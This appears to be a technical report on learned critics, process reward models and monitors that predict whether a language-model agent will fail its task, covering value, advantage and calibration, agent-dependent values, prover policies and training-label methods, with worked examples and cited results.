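# Learned value and progress estimators for predicting when a language-model agent will fail its task

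## What a success predictor for an agent estimates

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, clicking links or calling other software. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, sometimes a hundred times in one attempt. A success predictor is a second, learned model that estimates, while the attempt is still unfinished, the chance that it will succeed. An operator could use this score to decide when to stop a run, restart it or pass it to a person, but whether that is wise depends first on what the score means.

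### A coding run and a web run

In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real bug report and a copy of the software repository's code, and has to fix the bug. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had up to 100 steps per task. The report concerned the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent confirmed the bug and read the code of the subfigure class at step 5. At step 6 it went looking for a different class, wrongly believing that the spacing must come from there. It wrote out this wrong diagnosis in full at step 17 and made its first edit at step 23. The first explicit failure signal after that edit came at step 31. The run ended after 57 steps with a patch that did not fix the bug.

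The final check in this benchmark is a set of tests. According to *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), some tests fail on the unmodified code and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should still pass afterward.

A web run has the same structure. Suppose the task is to post a comment on a website. The agent opens the page (action) and receives its text (observation). It clicks the wrong button, lands on an unrelated page, and returns with the back button. It then leaves for the login page, logs in, comes back and posts the comment. A final check tests whether the comment appears on the site. The wrong click and the login detour are both examples from *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025).

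At step k, a live predictor may use the task, the first k actions and observations, and any reasoning the agent has written so far. It may not use later steps, the final answer or the result of the final check. In the Matplotlib run, a predictor at step 6 has only a few file reads and searches as evidence, because the agent has not yet made an edit. Some designs restrict the input further. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), for example, uses only the observable trajectory, which suits an operator who has no access to the agent's token probabilities.

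### Value, action value and advantage

Let x be the task, a an action and o an observation. The *prefix* after t steps is hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), and the *trajectory*, or run, is the full sequence up to the last step. The *policy* π is the model with its prompts and tools, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability π(a | hₜ). The outcome Y is 1 if the run passes the final check and 0 if it fails. The rest follows from these:

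- **Value:** V(hₜ) = Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ, π), the probability that this policy, continuing from this prefix, completes the task.
- **Action value:** Q(hₜ, a) = Pr(Y = 1 | hₜ, a, π), the same probability once the agent has taken action a.
- **Advantage, or progress:** A(hₜ, a) = Q(hₜ, a) − V(hₜ), the change that the action brings.

The value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so an action has a positive advantage when its value is above that average. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines the action value more generally, as an expected sum of discounted rewards. With a single reward of 1 for success at the end and no discount, that sum is the probability of success. Shen and colleagues also include the remaining step budget in the situation, since an agent with five steps left is less likely to succeed than one with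 fifty. All these quantities depend on the policy π, so a different agent at the same prefix can have a different value.

Anyone who can rebuild a situation can estimate its value, which isn't directly observable, by restarting the agent there many times and counting successes. Shen and colleagues did this for the Matplotlib run. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the prefix after step 5 and in none of 32 from the prefix after step 6. This method takes an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and a learned predictor is meant to produce a similar estimate with far less computation.

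In a toy task, a shopping agent has exactly four actions to order a shirt in size M. It first opens the right product five times in six, and if it opens a wrong one, it has no time to recover. It then selects M four times in five. If it selected L instead, it corrects the size with its third action one time in three. With its fourth action, it presses the confirm button nine times in ten, and otherwise the order lapses.

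The values come from working backwards. Before the last action, a correct basket is worth 0.90 and a wrong one nothing. A basket with size L before the third action is worth 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.30. Before the choice of size the value is 4/5 × 0.90 + 1/5 × 0.30 = 0.78, and at the start it is 5/6 × 0.78 = 0.65. Now take a run in which the agent picks the wrong size and then repairs it:

| Step | Action | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
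|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the right product | 0.65 | 0.78 | +0.13 |
| 2 | Selects size L | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.48 |
| 3 | Changes L to M | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 4 | Confirms the order | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The advantages add up to 0.35, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting value (0.65). A predictor that gave 0.30 after step 2 would have been exactly right. The run's later success doesn't show otherwise, because a single outcome cannot confirm or refute a probability.

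Repairs as clean as this one are rare in the measurements so far. Shen and colleagues found a clear recovery on only 2 of 47 curves. But they built curves only for failed runs, so the count excludes runs that a repair saved.

### Correctness, progress and success

Whether a step is correct, whether it has brought progress, and whether the run will succeed are separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same step. In the toy run, step 2 is wrong and sets progress back by 0.48, but the run still succeeds.

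The Matplotlib run has the opposite pattern. The command at step 6 was a harmless file search, so a reviewer checking commands for errors would have no reason to flag it. Yet the measured value fell to zero there because the agent had committed to a wrong idea. Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in the transcript. Three chose step 17, where the value was already down to 1 success in 16, and the fourth chose step 49, a passing test run. Over all 47 failed runs, 66% of such labels fell on steps where the measured success probability did not drop. With 16 continuations on each side of most labeled steps, the method can miss small drops, so the 66% is less reliable than the finding that only 4 of 95 distinct labeled steps showed a drop of 0.2 or more.

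Errors can also be useful. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyze data files by writing code. An agent that guesses a column name gets an error message and can then look up the real name. Existing step-scoring models gave such steps low scores even in runs that ended with the right answer. The same models missed silent errors. In one example, the code ran and the program reported that it had saved a map, but the map lacked the buffer zone the agent claimed to have drawn. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave their own model a three-level scale: 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for an error the agent can correct, and 0 for an error it cannot.

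Progress also differs from the likelihood of success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks steps by action value keeps the first and discards the second, because success is still more likely after the first. A step can also make progress while taking the agent visibly further from its goal. The web agent has to leave the page where its comment belongs and go to the login page, because it cannot post without logging in.

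### From mathematics to agents

The field's vocabulary comes from work on mathematical reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained one model on these labels and another on final answers alone, then used each to pick the best of many sampled solutions. The step-trained model did better, picking a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. Its score for a solution was the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step probabilities. This score measures correctness, so a solution with a mistake that the solver later repairs should score badly.

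*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced expensive human labels with automatic ones. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", had a language model finish the solution eight times from that step, and checked the answers. The label could be the share of correct completions, or 1 if any completion was correct. A model trained on the share learns something very close to a value, as *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) also notes. Such models were still called "process reward models", though they now predicted future success rather than the correctness of a step. Setlur and colleagues then argued for rewarding the change in success probability, which is the advantage.

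Work on agents understandably adopted this later meaning. In mathematics, a grader can often tell whether a line follows from the one before, but no such standard exists for an agent's action. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that developers therefore usually have to estimate an action's value from how runs eventually turn out. Choudhury accordingly defines a process reward model for agents as an action-value function. He adds that an agent's environment may respond in unknown and random ways, whereas the next state of a written proof is the proof with one more line.

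Researchers use the following terms inconsistently, so we define them here. In this report, a *critic* is any learned model that scores a prefix or a step for expected success. The word has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, and Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, reserve it for a model that estimates future reward from a partial sequence. An *outcome reward model* scores finished trajectories. A *process reward model* scores single steps or prefixes, and readers have to check whether its scores measure correctness or success.

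Estimators also differ in the form of their output. A *scalar critic* returns a number from one forward pass, while a *generative verifier* writes an assessment before its verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a generative process reward model, which writes a rationale for each step and then marks the step correct or incorrect. The verifier of Qiu and colleagues also runs its own code to test what the agent did.

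A *monitor* is a critic that runs alongside a working agent and can raise an alarm. It may be scalar or generative. The monitor in *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), for instance, is a prompted language model that receives the agent's reasoning, actions and observations turn by turn. Its instructions are to raise an alarm at clear signs of failure, such as a loop or a repeated failed action, and otherwise to continue monitoring.

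### Measuring a monitor on ten runs

Suppose that at step 10 a monitor estimates each of ten runs' probability of failure, and the developer lets all ten finish to see which ones fail.

| Run | Failure score at step 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | failed |
| B | 0.80 | failed |
| C | 0.70 | succeeded |
| D | 0.55 | failed |
| E | 0.35 | succeeded |
| F | 0.25 | succeeded |
| G | 0.20 | failed |
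| H | 0.10 | succeeded |
| I | 0.05 | succeeded |
| J | 0.05 | succeeded |

With an alarm threshold of 0.50, the monitor flags runs A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four failures, so its *failure recall* is 75%. It would also stop run C, one of the six successes. Its *false-stop rate* (also called the false-positive rate), the share of successful runs it stops, is therefore 17%. The share of alarms that are false is different: it is one in four here, and it depends on how common failure is. Raising the threshold to 0.75 avoids stopping any successful run but catches only half the failures. Lowering it to 0.15 catches every failure but stops half the successful runs.

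*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one failed and one successful run, and the failed run scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A monitor can have a high AUROC by detecting hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong, so some studies also report a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same agent.

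*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The four flagged runs have an average score of 0.75, and three of them failed. The other six average 0.17, and one of them failed. The monitor is therefore well calibrated on this tiny sample. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but the flagged runs would then average 0.38 against a failure rate of 75%. A monitor that gave every run 0.40 would match the overall failure rate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

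All of these figures depend on when during the run the prediction is made. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared an outside monitor with the agent's own stated confidence on web research tasks. Halfway through the runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.560 for stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence did better, with 0.933 against the monitor's 0.806. Results on finished runs are therefore poor evidence of how well an estimator can predict failure while the agent is still working.

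### Four uses, and why the alarm is different

The oldest use of these scores is to have a critic select one of several attempts by the agent, which is how Lightman and colleagues tested their models. A critic can also guide a search. Xi and colleagues expand several partial runs at a time, keep those with the best scores and drop the rest. Developers also use critics in training, where a score for each step gives the learning algorithm more information than a single verdict at the end. The remaining use is to warn during a run that the agent is likely to fail.

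An alarm, the main concern here, requires more of a critic than selection does. When a critic picks one of eight attempts at a task, only the order of their scores matters, so scoring all eight too high by the same amount does no harm. An alarm usually concerns a single run, so the operator has to compare its score with a fixed threshold, and do so before the decisive evidence is available. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* frames the problem as catching as many failing runs as possible without stopping more than an operator-chosen share of successful runs by mistake. *Divergent Paths* (2026) lets the predictor abstain, so that a run stops early only when the predicted probability of success or of failure passes a set level, and otherwise continues to its end.

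## Why the same situation has a different value for a different agent

Value depends on both the prefix and the policy that continues from it. Replacing the agent can therefore change the value, and also which next action is best, even if the task, the files and every earlier action stay the same.

### Two agents and two routes

Suppose an agent has to correct the prices on several hundred product pages. It can write one script that edits them all, which is short but hard, or work through a bulk-edit form in five easy steps that must all succeed. Agent A gets the script right with probability 0.9 and agent B with probability 0.3. On the form, A completes each step with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.85.

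| Route | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Short: one hard step | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Long: five easy steps | 0.95⁵ = 0.77 | 0.85⁵ = 0.44 |
| Better route | short | long |

A critic that had learned A's action values perfectly would rate the script higher than the long route. If B therefore chose the script, its chance of success would fall from 0.44 to 0.30. If the same critic were used to monitor B, it would overestimate B's chance of success by 0.60 on the script and by 0.33 on the long route. Progress also depends on the agent. If each agent chose between the routes at random, starting the script would have an advantage of +0.06 for A and −0.07 for B.

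The same model can count as two agents if it runs under two different step limits. Xi and colleagues allowed six actions per task in a simulated web shop. Making a wrong click and going back uses two of those six, but the same detour would matter much less with a limit of 20.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that a process reward model receives neither the language model nor the inference method as input, although the chance of success depends on both. An agent that succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, to have probability C of at least one success. With C = 0.99, agent A needs two attempts at the script and agent B needs 13. An operator who used A's value for B would allow only two attempts, which give B a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

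Park and colleagues applied this rule to mathematics problems with up to 64 attempts each. With an off-the-shelf process reward model, the rule used about one attempt per problem on the MATH500 benchmark for all six language models, although their single-attempt accuracy ranged from 23% to 80%. The weakest, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, stayed at 23%, compared with 48% when it used all 64 attempts. With a recalibrated reward model, the rule used 64% of the available attempts for this model, and its accuracy reached 46%.

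### Two sources of error on a new agent

Let C(h) be a critic's score for prefix h, and V(h; A) the value of that prefix for agent A. If A supplied the training runs and B is the new agent, the critic's error on B splits into two parts:

C(h) − V(h; B) = [C(h) − V(h; A)] + [V(h; A) − V(h; B)]

By the triangle inequality, the size of the total error is at most the sum of the sizes of the two parts, and it can be smaller because the parts may cancel. For example, if the true value of A's script is 0.90 for A and 0.30 for B, a critic that gave it 0.80 would be wrong by 0.10 about A, and the agents differ by 0.60. Its error on B would be 0.50, which is less than the sum of 0.70.

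The first bracket is the error the critic would make even about A. It tends to grow under *state shift*, when B reaches prefixes that were missing from the training data. The second bracket is *target shift*, where a prefix has a different success probability for B than for A, even if it was in the training data. A low error on A's held-out runs does not rule out either shift, because those runs contain only A's prefixes and outcomes.

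*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this split and tests for both parts on mathematics problems with images. With the labeling policy unchanged, the critic's errors centered on zero for held-out problems from a collection seen in training and were substantially larger for a collection absent from training. The researchers then had a weaker, two-billion-parameter model continue from each prefix 16 times. The critic's scores were too high on average for this model, even on a collection seen in training, which comes close to isolating target shift. The bias was larger on an unseen collection, but there the weaker model had also written the prefixes, so both shifts were present.

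Park and colleagues report that the bias grows as the agent gets weaker, but their results only partly support this. On MATH500, the average gap between score and success rate was 0.10 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.28 for the small Llama model, which broadly fits the pattern. On harder competition problems, however, the small Llama model had the smallest gap of the six models (0.24), and a much more capable reasoning model had the largest (0.51). Each model also wrote its own solutions, so these figures combine the two shifts.

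### Which remedy fits which shift

A developer can address state shift by running B, saving the prefixes it reaches and adding them to the critic's training data. Addressing target shift requires new outcomes, so B has to finish the task, including from prefixes where the critic already predicts A's success well. Complete runs of B supply both the prefixes and the outcomes. To find out which shift causes more error, a developer could restart both agents many times from a sample of B's prefixes. The gap between the critic's score and A's success rate estimates the error from state shift, and the gap between the two agents' success rates estimates the error from target shift.

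Recalibration takes less work because it keeps the critic's score for each prefix and only learns a new mapping from scores to success rates, using a limited number of B's outcomes. This works if B's success rate differs from A's by about the same amount across prefixes with the same score. Park and colleagues tried three standard methods that shift or rescale all scores by a common rule. These helped with weak models whose scores were consistently too high, but typically failed on the harder competition problems. In the two-route example, no order-preserving adjustment can help, because it would still rank the script above the form.

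Their method retrains the critic's output layer, so the correction can vary with the kind of question and the position of the step. For 500 training questions, they sampled solutions and measured how often the language model succeeded when continuing from each prefix. The new layer predicts several quantiles of that success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points, and a cautious operator can use the lowest. For the reasoning model on competition problems, the average gap fell from 0.51 to 0.07. A small average gap can be misleading on very hard problems, because a critic that always predicts near-certain failure is well calibrated if nearly every attempt fails. When the researchers gave each score range equal weight, gaps of 0.13 to 0.40 remained on the competition problems.

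Qiao and colleagues train several critics and give more weight to those with lower scores. They report more accurate estimates on their benchmarks. But this correction can only lower scores, so it suits cases where the policy continuing the task is weaker than the labeling policy. For a stronger agent, the critic's scores are already too low, and lowering them further would make a monitor stop more runs that were going to succeed.

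A value model can also take information about the policy as an input. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives its value model a list of earlier prompts, each marked with whether the policy solved it, and the model predicts the policy's chance of solving a new prompt. A new policy then needs a new list but no retraining. During training, the model could reduce its error just by learning which policies are strong overall, so *V0* adds a loss term that compares prompts for the same policy. On three language models in the first round of training, its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, against 0.64 to 0.73 for a conventional value model. *V0.5* (2026) uses the same estimator as a prior when few training runs are available. But both predict success before the first action, and a list of solved and unsolved prompts contains little direct information about how an agent behaves once something has gone wrong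 halfway through a task.

### Mistakes, unfamiliar prefixes and recovery

Agents often differ most in what happens after a mistake. Every action stays in the history, which affects the next action. In the Matplotlib run, the agent's written misdiagnosis was part of the prefix when it made its first edit. An agent that avoided the mistake would not have produced this prefix, so a critic trained on its runs would have had no such example.

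Even rare mistakes add up over a long run. Suppose that at each step B has a 3% chance of making an error of a kind absent from A's runs, and that B's history never resembles A's again after such an error. After 10 steps, 74% of B's runs would still resemble A's. After 50 steps, 22% would. The assumption is pessimistic, because agents repair some errors and critics can generalize to some new ones. Still, it gives a reason to check a critic separately at late steps, where state shift could offset the benefit of having more evidence. A stronger agent can also cause state shift by reaching late stages of a task that a weaker one never reached.

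How much an error lowers the value of a situation depends on how well the agent can recover from it. In the earlier toy shopping task, the agent corrected a wrong shirt size one time in three, so a basket with size L had a value of 0.30. Suppose a second agent is identical except that it corrects the size nine times in ten. For this agent, the same basket has a value of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the value before the choice of size rises from 0.78 to 0.88. Selecting L therefore lowers the value by 0.48 for the first agent but only 0.07 for the second. A rule that stops runs scoring below 0.50 would be reasonable for the first agent, but if it applied the first agent's scores to the second, it would stop runs that would have succeeded about four times in five.

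A critic trained on an agent that seldom recovers from errors tends to treat a visible error as a sign of failure, while one trained on an agent that recovers easily may give the same error too little weight.

### Measuring progress under a prover policy

Setlur and colleagues treat the dependence on a policy as a design choice. For training and search, they propose measuring the progress of one agent's steps by the success of a different policy, which they call the *prover*. If μ is the prover, the progress of action a is

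A(h, a; μ) = Q(h, a; μ) − V(h; μ)

The base agent chooses the action, and the prover's chance of finishing determines how much progress that action made. The method adds a weighted amount of this progress to the base agent's own action value, so the prover supplements the base agent's estimate.

"Rewarding Progress" gives two reasons for not using the base agent as its own prover, the model whose chance of success is used to score each step. First, in reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent with its own advantages leads to the same update as rewarding only the final outcome. Second, if the agent almost never solves a problem, its success probability is close to zero before and after nearly every step, so the difference is also close to zero. A very weak prover has the same problem.

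A very strong prover is uninformative for the opposite reason, because it can finish the task from almost anywhere. It succeeds equally often before and after a step that merely restates the question, and a real insight by the base agent may not change its success rate either. When Setlur and colleagues trained with action values from strong provers, the resulting policies only rephrased the question.

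Best-of-K provers make both limits easy to calculate. Such a prover makes K attempts from the current point and succeeds if any of them is correct, so a success probability of q becomes 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the base agent would succeed with probability 0.20 after a good step and 0.05 after a poor one:

| Prover | After the good step | After the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
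| Best of 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Best of 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In experiments with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems, best-of-4 worked better as a prover for search than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The strongest available model was not always the most useful prover either. For a 27-billion-parameter base model, a nine-billion-parameter prover worked better than the base model itself. In reinforcement learning, the two-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both base models tested, including one with nine billion parameters.

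In their theory, a useful prover's advantages must vary enough between the base agent's possible actions and must not conflict too strongly with the base agent's own advantages. Agent A in the two-route example would be a bad prover for agent B, because it gives B credit for starting a script that B usually gets wrong. Prover scores can be useful for training B, but they are poor forecasts for an operator watching B because they estimate the prover's success rather than B's.

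Later work has mostly looked for closer or less compute-intensive substitutes for a separate prover. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version in which the prover is the current policy's own best-of-N. The formula above gives this prover's value from the policy's sampled success rate, so no additional model is needed. In this special case, the policy's own chance of success can be recovered from the prover's value. For example, a best-of-4 value of 0.59 corresponds to 0.20 for a single attempt.

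For agents, Xi and colleagues dropped the separate prover and trained their critic on the agent's own action values, with an added loss term for the change in value from one step to the next. Results got worse when they removed that term. They assume that the environment responds predictably when they derive the change in value. If a page sometimes fails to load, a drop in value between two steps may reflect bad luck rather than a bad action. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) addresses random environments by computing an action's advantage from a trained policy and the reference policy used in its training. That advantage is relative to the optimal policy for the training objective, which again may not be the agent being run.

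In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate values with a policy that moves at random. Their four-billion-parameter agent takes three to six seconds per step, while the random policy can play more than 1,000 continuations of the number puzzle 2048 in under three seconds. They acknowledge that the resulting values are theoretically inferior to the agent's own, but training with these values raised the average 2048 score of an already fine-tuned agent from 3,335 to 4,504. Despite the warning about weak provers, random play is useful here because 2048 awards points for every merge, so even random moves can distinguish better positions from worse ones. In a coding task with a single test at the end, random actions would almost never succeed, so every prefix would get a value near zero.

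### Targets that depend less on the agent

A developer who wants one critic for many agents may prefer a target that does not depend on any policy. The clearest example is the logical correctness of a step. Selecting size L when the customer asked for M is wrong whichever agent does it, so the label stays valid when the agent changes. But the label is also the same whether the agent will repair the error one time in three or nine times in ten. In the two-route example, starting the script and opening the form are both correct first steps, so correctness cannot determine which one B should take.

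Contribution to the task is a somewhat richer target. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scores how well an agent operating a graphical interface carried out an action, separately scores how much the surrounding group of actions contributed to the task, and multiplies the two. An accurate click in a useless detour therefore receives little reward. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) keeps the rewards for verified steps even when the run is incomplete and its outcome reward is zero. This helps in training because two failed runs can receive different credit, but it also means that a run can collect a lot of step reward and still fail.

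The values in a training target can depend on the policy that collected the data, even when the target has a guarantee that holds for any policy. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train robots with a reward that compares how often a state and action occurred in successful and in failed episodes. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, maximizing this reward also maximizes task success, whichever policy collected the episodes, because if success followed from a state and action once, it is possible from there again. A forecast, however, requires the probability of success, and the size of the reward depends on the policy that collected the data. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two frequencies equals the odds of success after that action divided by the overall odds. If A and B each tried both routes equally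 often, the ratio for the script would be 1.75 in A's data and 0.72 in B's. The logarithm of the ratio, which is part of the reward, would be positive for A and negative for B.

A count of completed subgoals is the same for any agent in the same situation, at least when a program can check the subgoals. After three steps of the five-step form, the count is three for both A and B. But A completes the remaining two steps with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.72, and the count doesn't show this difference. Checklist scores have the same limit. A developer can still use the count as an input to a forecast by measuring how often each agent finishes from each count. For a new agent, the developer can keep the same counting method and measure only the success rates again.

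## How training labels for critics are produced

A finished run shows whether the agent succeeded, but not how likely success was at step 6 or step 20. To train a critic, a developer needs a target number, or label, for the run up to each of these steps. The label can come from extra runs, the critic's own later scores, the final outcome, checks made along the way, or a human or model judge. These sources differ in cost and typical error, and only some yield a score that an operator can read as a probability of success.

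### Restarting the agent from each prefix

Monte Carlo continuation is the restart method that produced the success rates for the Matplotlib run. The label is the share of n continuations from a prefix that succeed, and on average it equals the prefix's value for the agent that continues it. A single label can be far off, because its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true value. With p = 0.5 and n = 8, the standard error is 0.18, and the label would be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 about 29% of the time.

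Progress is harder to label than value because it is the difference between two value estimates. With eight continuations for each estimate and values near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.25. In the toy shopping run, only two of the four actions changed the chance of success by more than 0.25.

Labeling the prefix before each action of a 30-step run, with eight continuations per prefix, takes 30 × 8 = 240 continuations. If each continuation also ended at step 30, together they would add 3,720 steps, 124 times as many as the original run. Halving the standard error would take four times as many continuations.

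Xi and colleagues tested Monte Carlo labels using the simpler variant from *Math-Shepherd*, in which a step gets the label 1 if any continuation from it succeeds. They sampled 16 continuations per step. By the best-of-K formula from the previous section, a prefix with a true value of 0.05 would get the label 1 in 56% of cases, and one with a true value of 0.20 would get it in 97%. Such labels show where success is possible, but a critic trained on them will greatly overestimate the chance that a single run succeeds.

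Restarting also requires a copy of the environment. The agent's history is text and easy to copy, and a coding agent's container can usually be saved too. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent moves a report to a new folder, then searches it, sorts it and compares it with an older version. A restart after the first request has to include the moved file. On live services, a restart may be impossible. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot take back an email and cannot always recover a deleted file, and that eight continuations of a purchase could produce eight orders. Replaying the recorded actions from the beginning has the same side effects, and it fails if the website responds differently the second time. The method is therefore mostly limited to simulators and sandboxes.

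Choudhury runs the agent many times on the same task, always from the beginning rather than restarting partway through, and stores each run under every combination of situation and action it passes through. The label for a combination is the average return of all the runs that share it. This needs only complete runs, which can proceed in parallel. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores with a limit of 30 actions, he collected 10,000 runs per round, trained a critic on the averages, and then trained the agent against the critic. After three rounds, the success rate of a three-billion-parameter Llama agent on unseen games had risen from 64.9% to 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when the critic also chose the best of 16 proposed actions at every turn.

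The averages are more reliable when more runs reach the same situation. Choudhury defines the situation as the full history, so two runs share an entry only if all their earlier actions and observations match. When only one run reaches an entry, the entry's label is that run's outcome. Choudhury ran into this problem when trying to train a critic on comparisons between actions from the same situation, because the agent had visited few situations more than once.

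Label noise can also disrupt the agent's training. In one of Choudhury's experiments with 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered, which he attributes to noise in the critic. Training was much steadier when he mixed in the advantage under a reference policy, estimated from 70,000 runs, and the agent reached 82%. But the mixed target is half one policy's action value and half another's advantage, so it doesn't estimate any agent's chance of success and is unsuitable for a monitor.

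In *AgentPro*, Deng, Fan and colleagues generate step labels with Monte Carlo tree search. This method grows a tree of partial runs and credits each result to every step on the path to it, so one continuation contributes to the labels of several prefixes. It still has to return to earlier situations, and Choudhury found it harder to scale than independent runs because the branches have to wait for one another. The search also favors promising branches, so its averages can be higher than the success rate of an agent working without search.

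### Labels from the critic's own later scores

Temporal-difference learning needs no continuations because the critic's score for a later step becomes part of the label for an earlier one. Xi and colleagues use it with *generalized advantage estimation*, a way of combining score changes over many steps. Let q(t) be the critic's current score for action t, and r(t) the reward at that step, which is zero before the end. The label Q̂(t) follows from three equations:

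- δ(t) = r(t) + γq(t) − q(t−1)
- Â(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …
- Q̂(t) = Â(t) + q(t−1)

δ(t) is the change in the critic's score at action t, plus any reward. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count toward the current action. For the last action, the label is the outcome.

If there is no discount (γ = 1) and the outcome replaces the last score, the label is a weighted average of the outcome and the critic's scores from step t onward. The outcome has weight λ^(T−t), where T is the number of steps. Suppose a five-step run fails after the critic scored its first four actions 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3. With λ = 0.95, the value Xi and colleagues chose, the first action gets the label 0.11. With λ = 0.5 it gets 0.59, because the label then depends mostly on the critic's high early scores.

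The longer the run, the less the final outcome contributes to the labels of early actions. At λ = 0.95, the outcome's weight in the label of the first action is 0.77 in a six-step run, 0.38 in a 20-step run and 0.006 in a 100-step run. Labels in short tasks are therefore close to the final outcome. In a long coding run, early labels consist almost entirely of the critic's own scores, which mean little at the start of training. Information about the outcome reaches these labels only after many updates, and any systematic error in the later scores spreads to the earlier ones.

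The loss has two terms, which Xi and colleagues call *promise* and *progress*. If e(t) = q(t) − Q̂(t) is the critic's error at step t, the loss is

L = ½e(t)² + β(e(t) − e(t−1))²

with β = 1 in their experiments. The promise term penalizes scores at the wrong level, and the progress term penalizes a wrong change between neighboring steps. A critic that is 0.2 too high throughout a run pays nothing under the progress term. One that is 0.2 too high at one step and 0.2 too low at the next pays 0.16 there, against only 0.02 per step under the promise term.

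This critic was tested on WebShop (a simulated store with 1.18 million products), BabyAI (a grid world with doors, keys and boxes) and TextCraft (crafting items by Minecraft's recipes). Agents could take up to 6 actions in WebShop and 20 in each of the other two. The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter Qwen agent in a search that keeps eight partial runs and expands each into eight candidates. The numbers are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards.

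| How the critic got its labels | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of finished runs only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Outcome copied to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeds | 70.5 | 88.3 | not reported |
| Temporal difference with progress term | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains over copied outcomes are large on WebShop and TextCraft but negligible on BabyAI, and each test set has only about 100 tasks. These results all come from using the critic for selection, so they don't show that it is calibrated. Xi and colleagues collected training runs at a sampling temperature of 1.0 but ran the search at 0.7, which makes the agent's choices less random, so even perfect labels would have described a slightly different policy from the one tested.

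Monte Carlo labeling used 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal-difference labeling on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The paper's better-known claim, that the method is more than eight times as compute-efficient, refers to the number of attempts needed when the critic selects among finished runs, not to the tokens used for labeling. The Monte Carlo critic in this comparison was trained on the any-success label, so the results don't show how temporal-difference labels would compare with success shares.

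### Copying the final outcome to every prefix

The least expensive method gives every prefix of a successful run the label 1 and every prefix of a failed run the label 0. Many of these *hindsight labels* are wrong as judgments of individual steps. Fan and colleagues measured how often this happens, using human labels for runs on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
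|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over Wikipedia) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA (research on the open web) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service dialogues) | 47.3% | 8.0% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 64.3% | 3.8% |

The shares in the middle column are somewhat low because the annotators also marked sound steps as incorrect if those steps depended on an earlier mistake.

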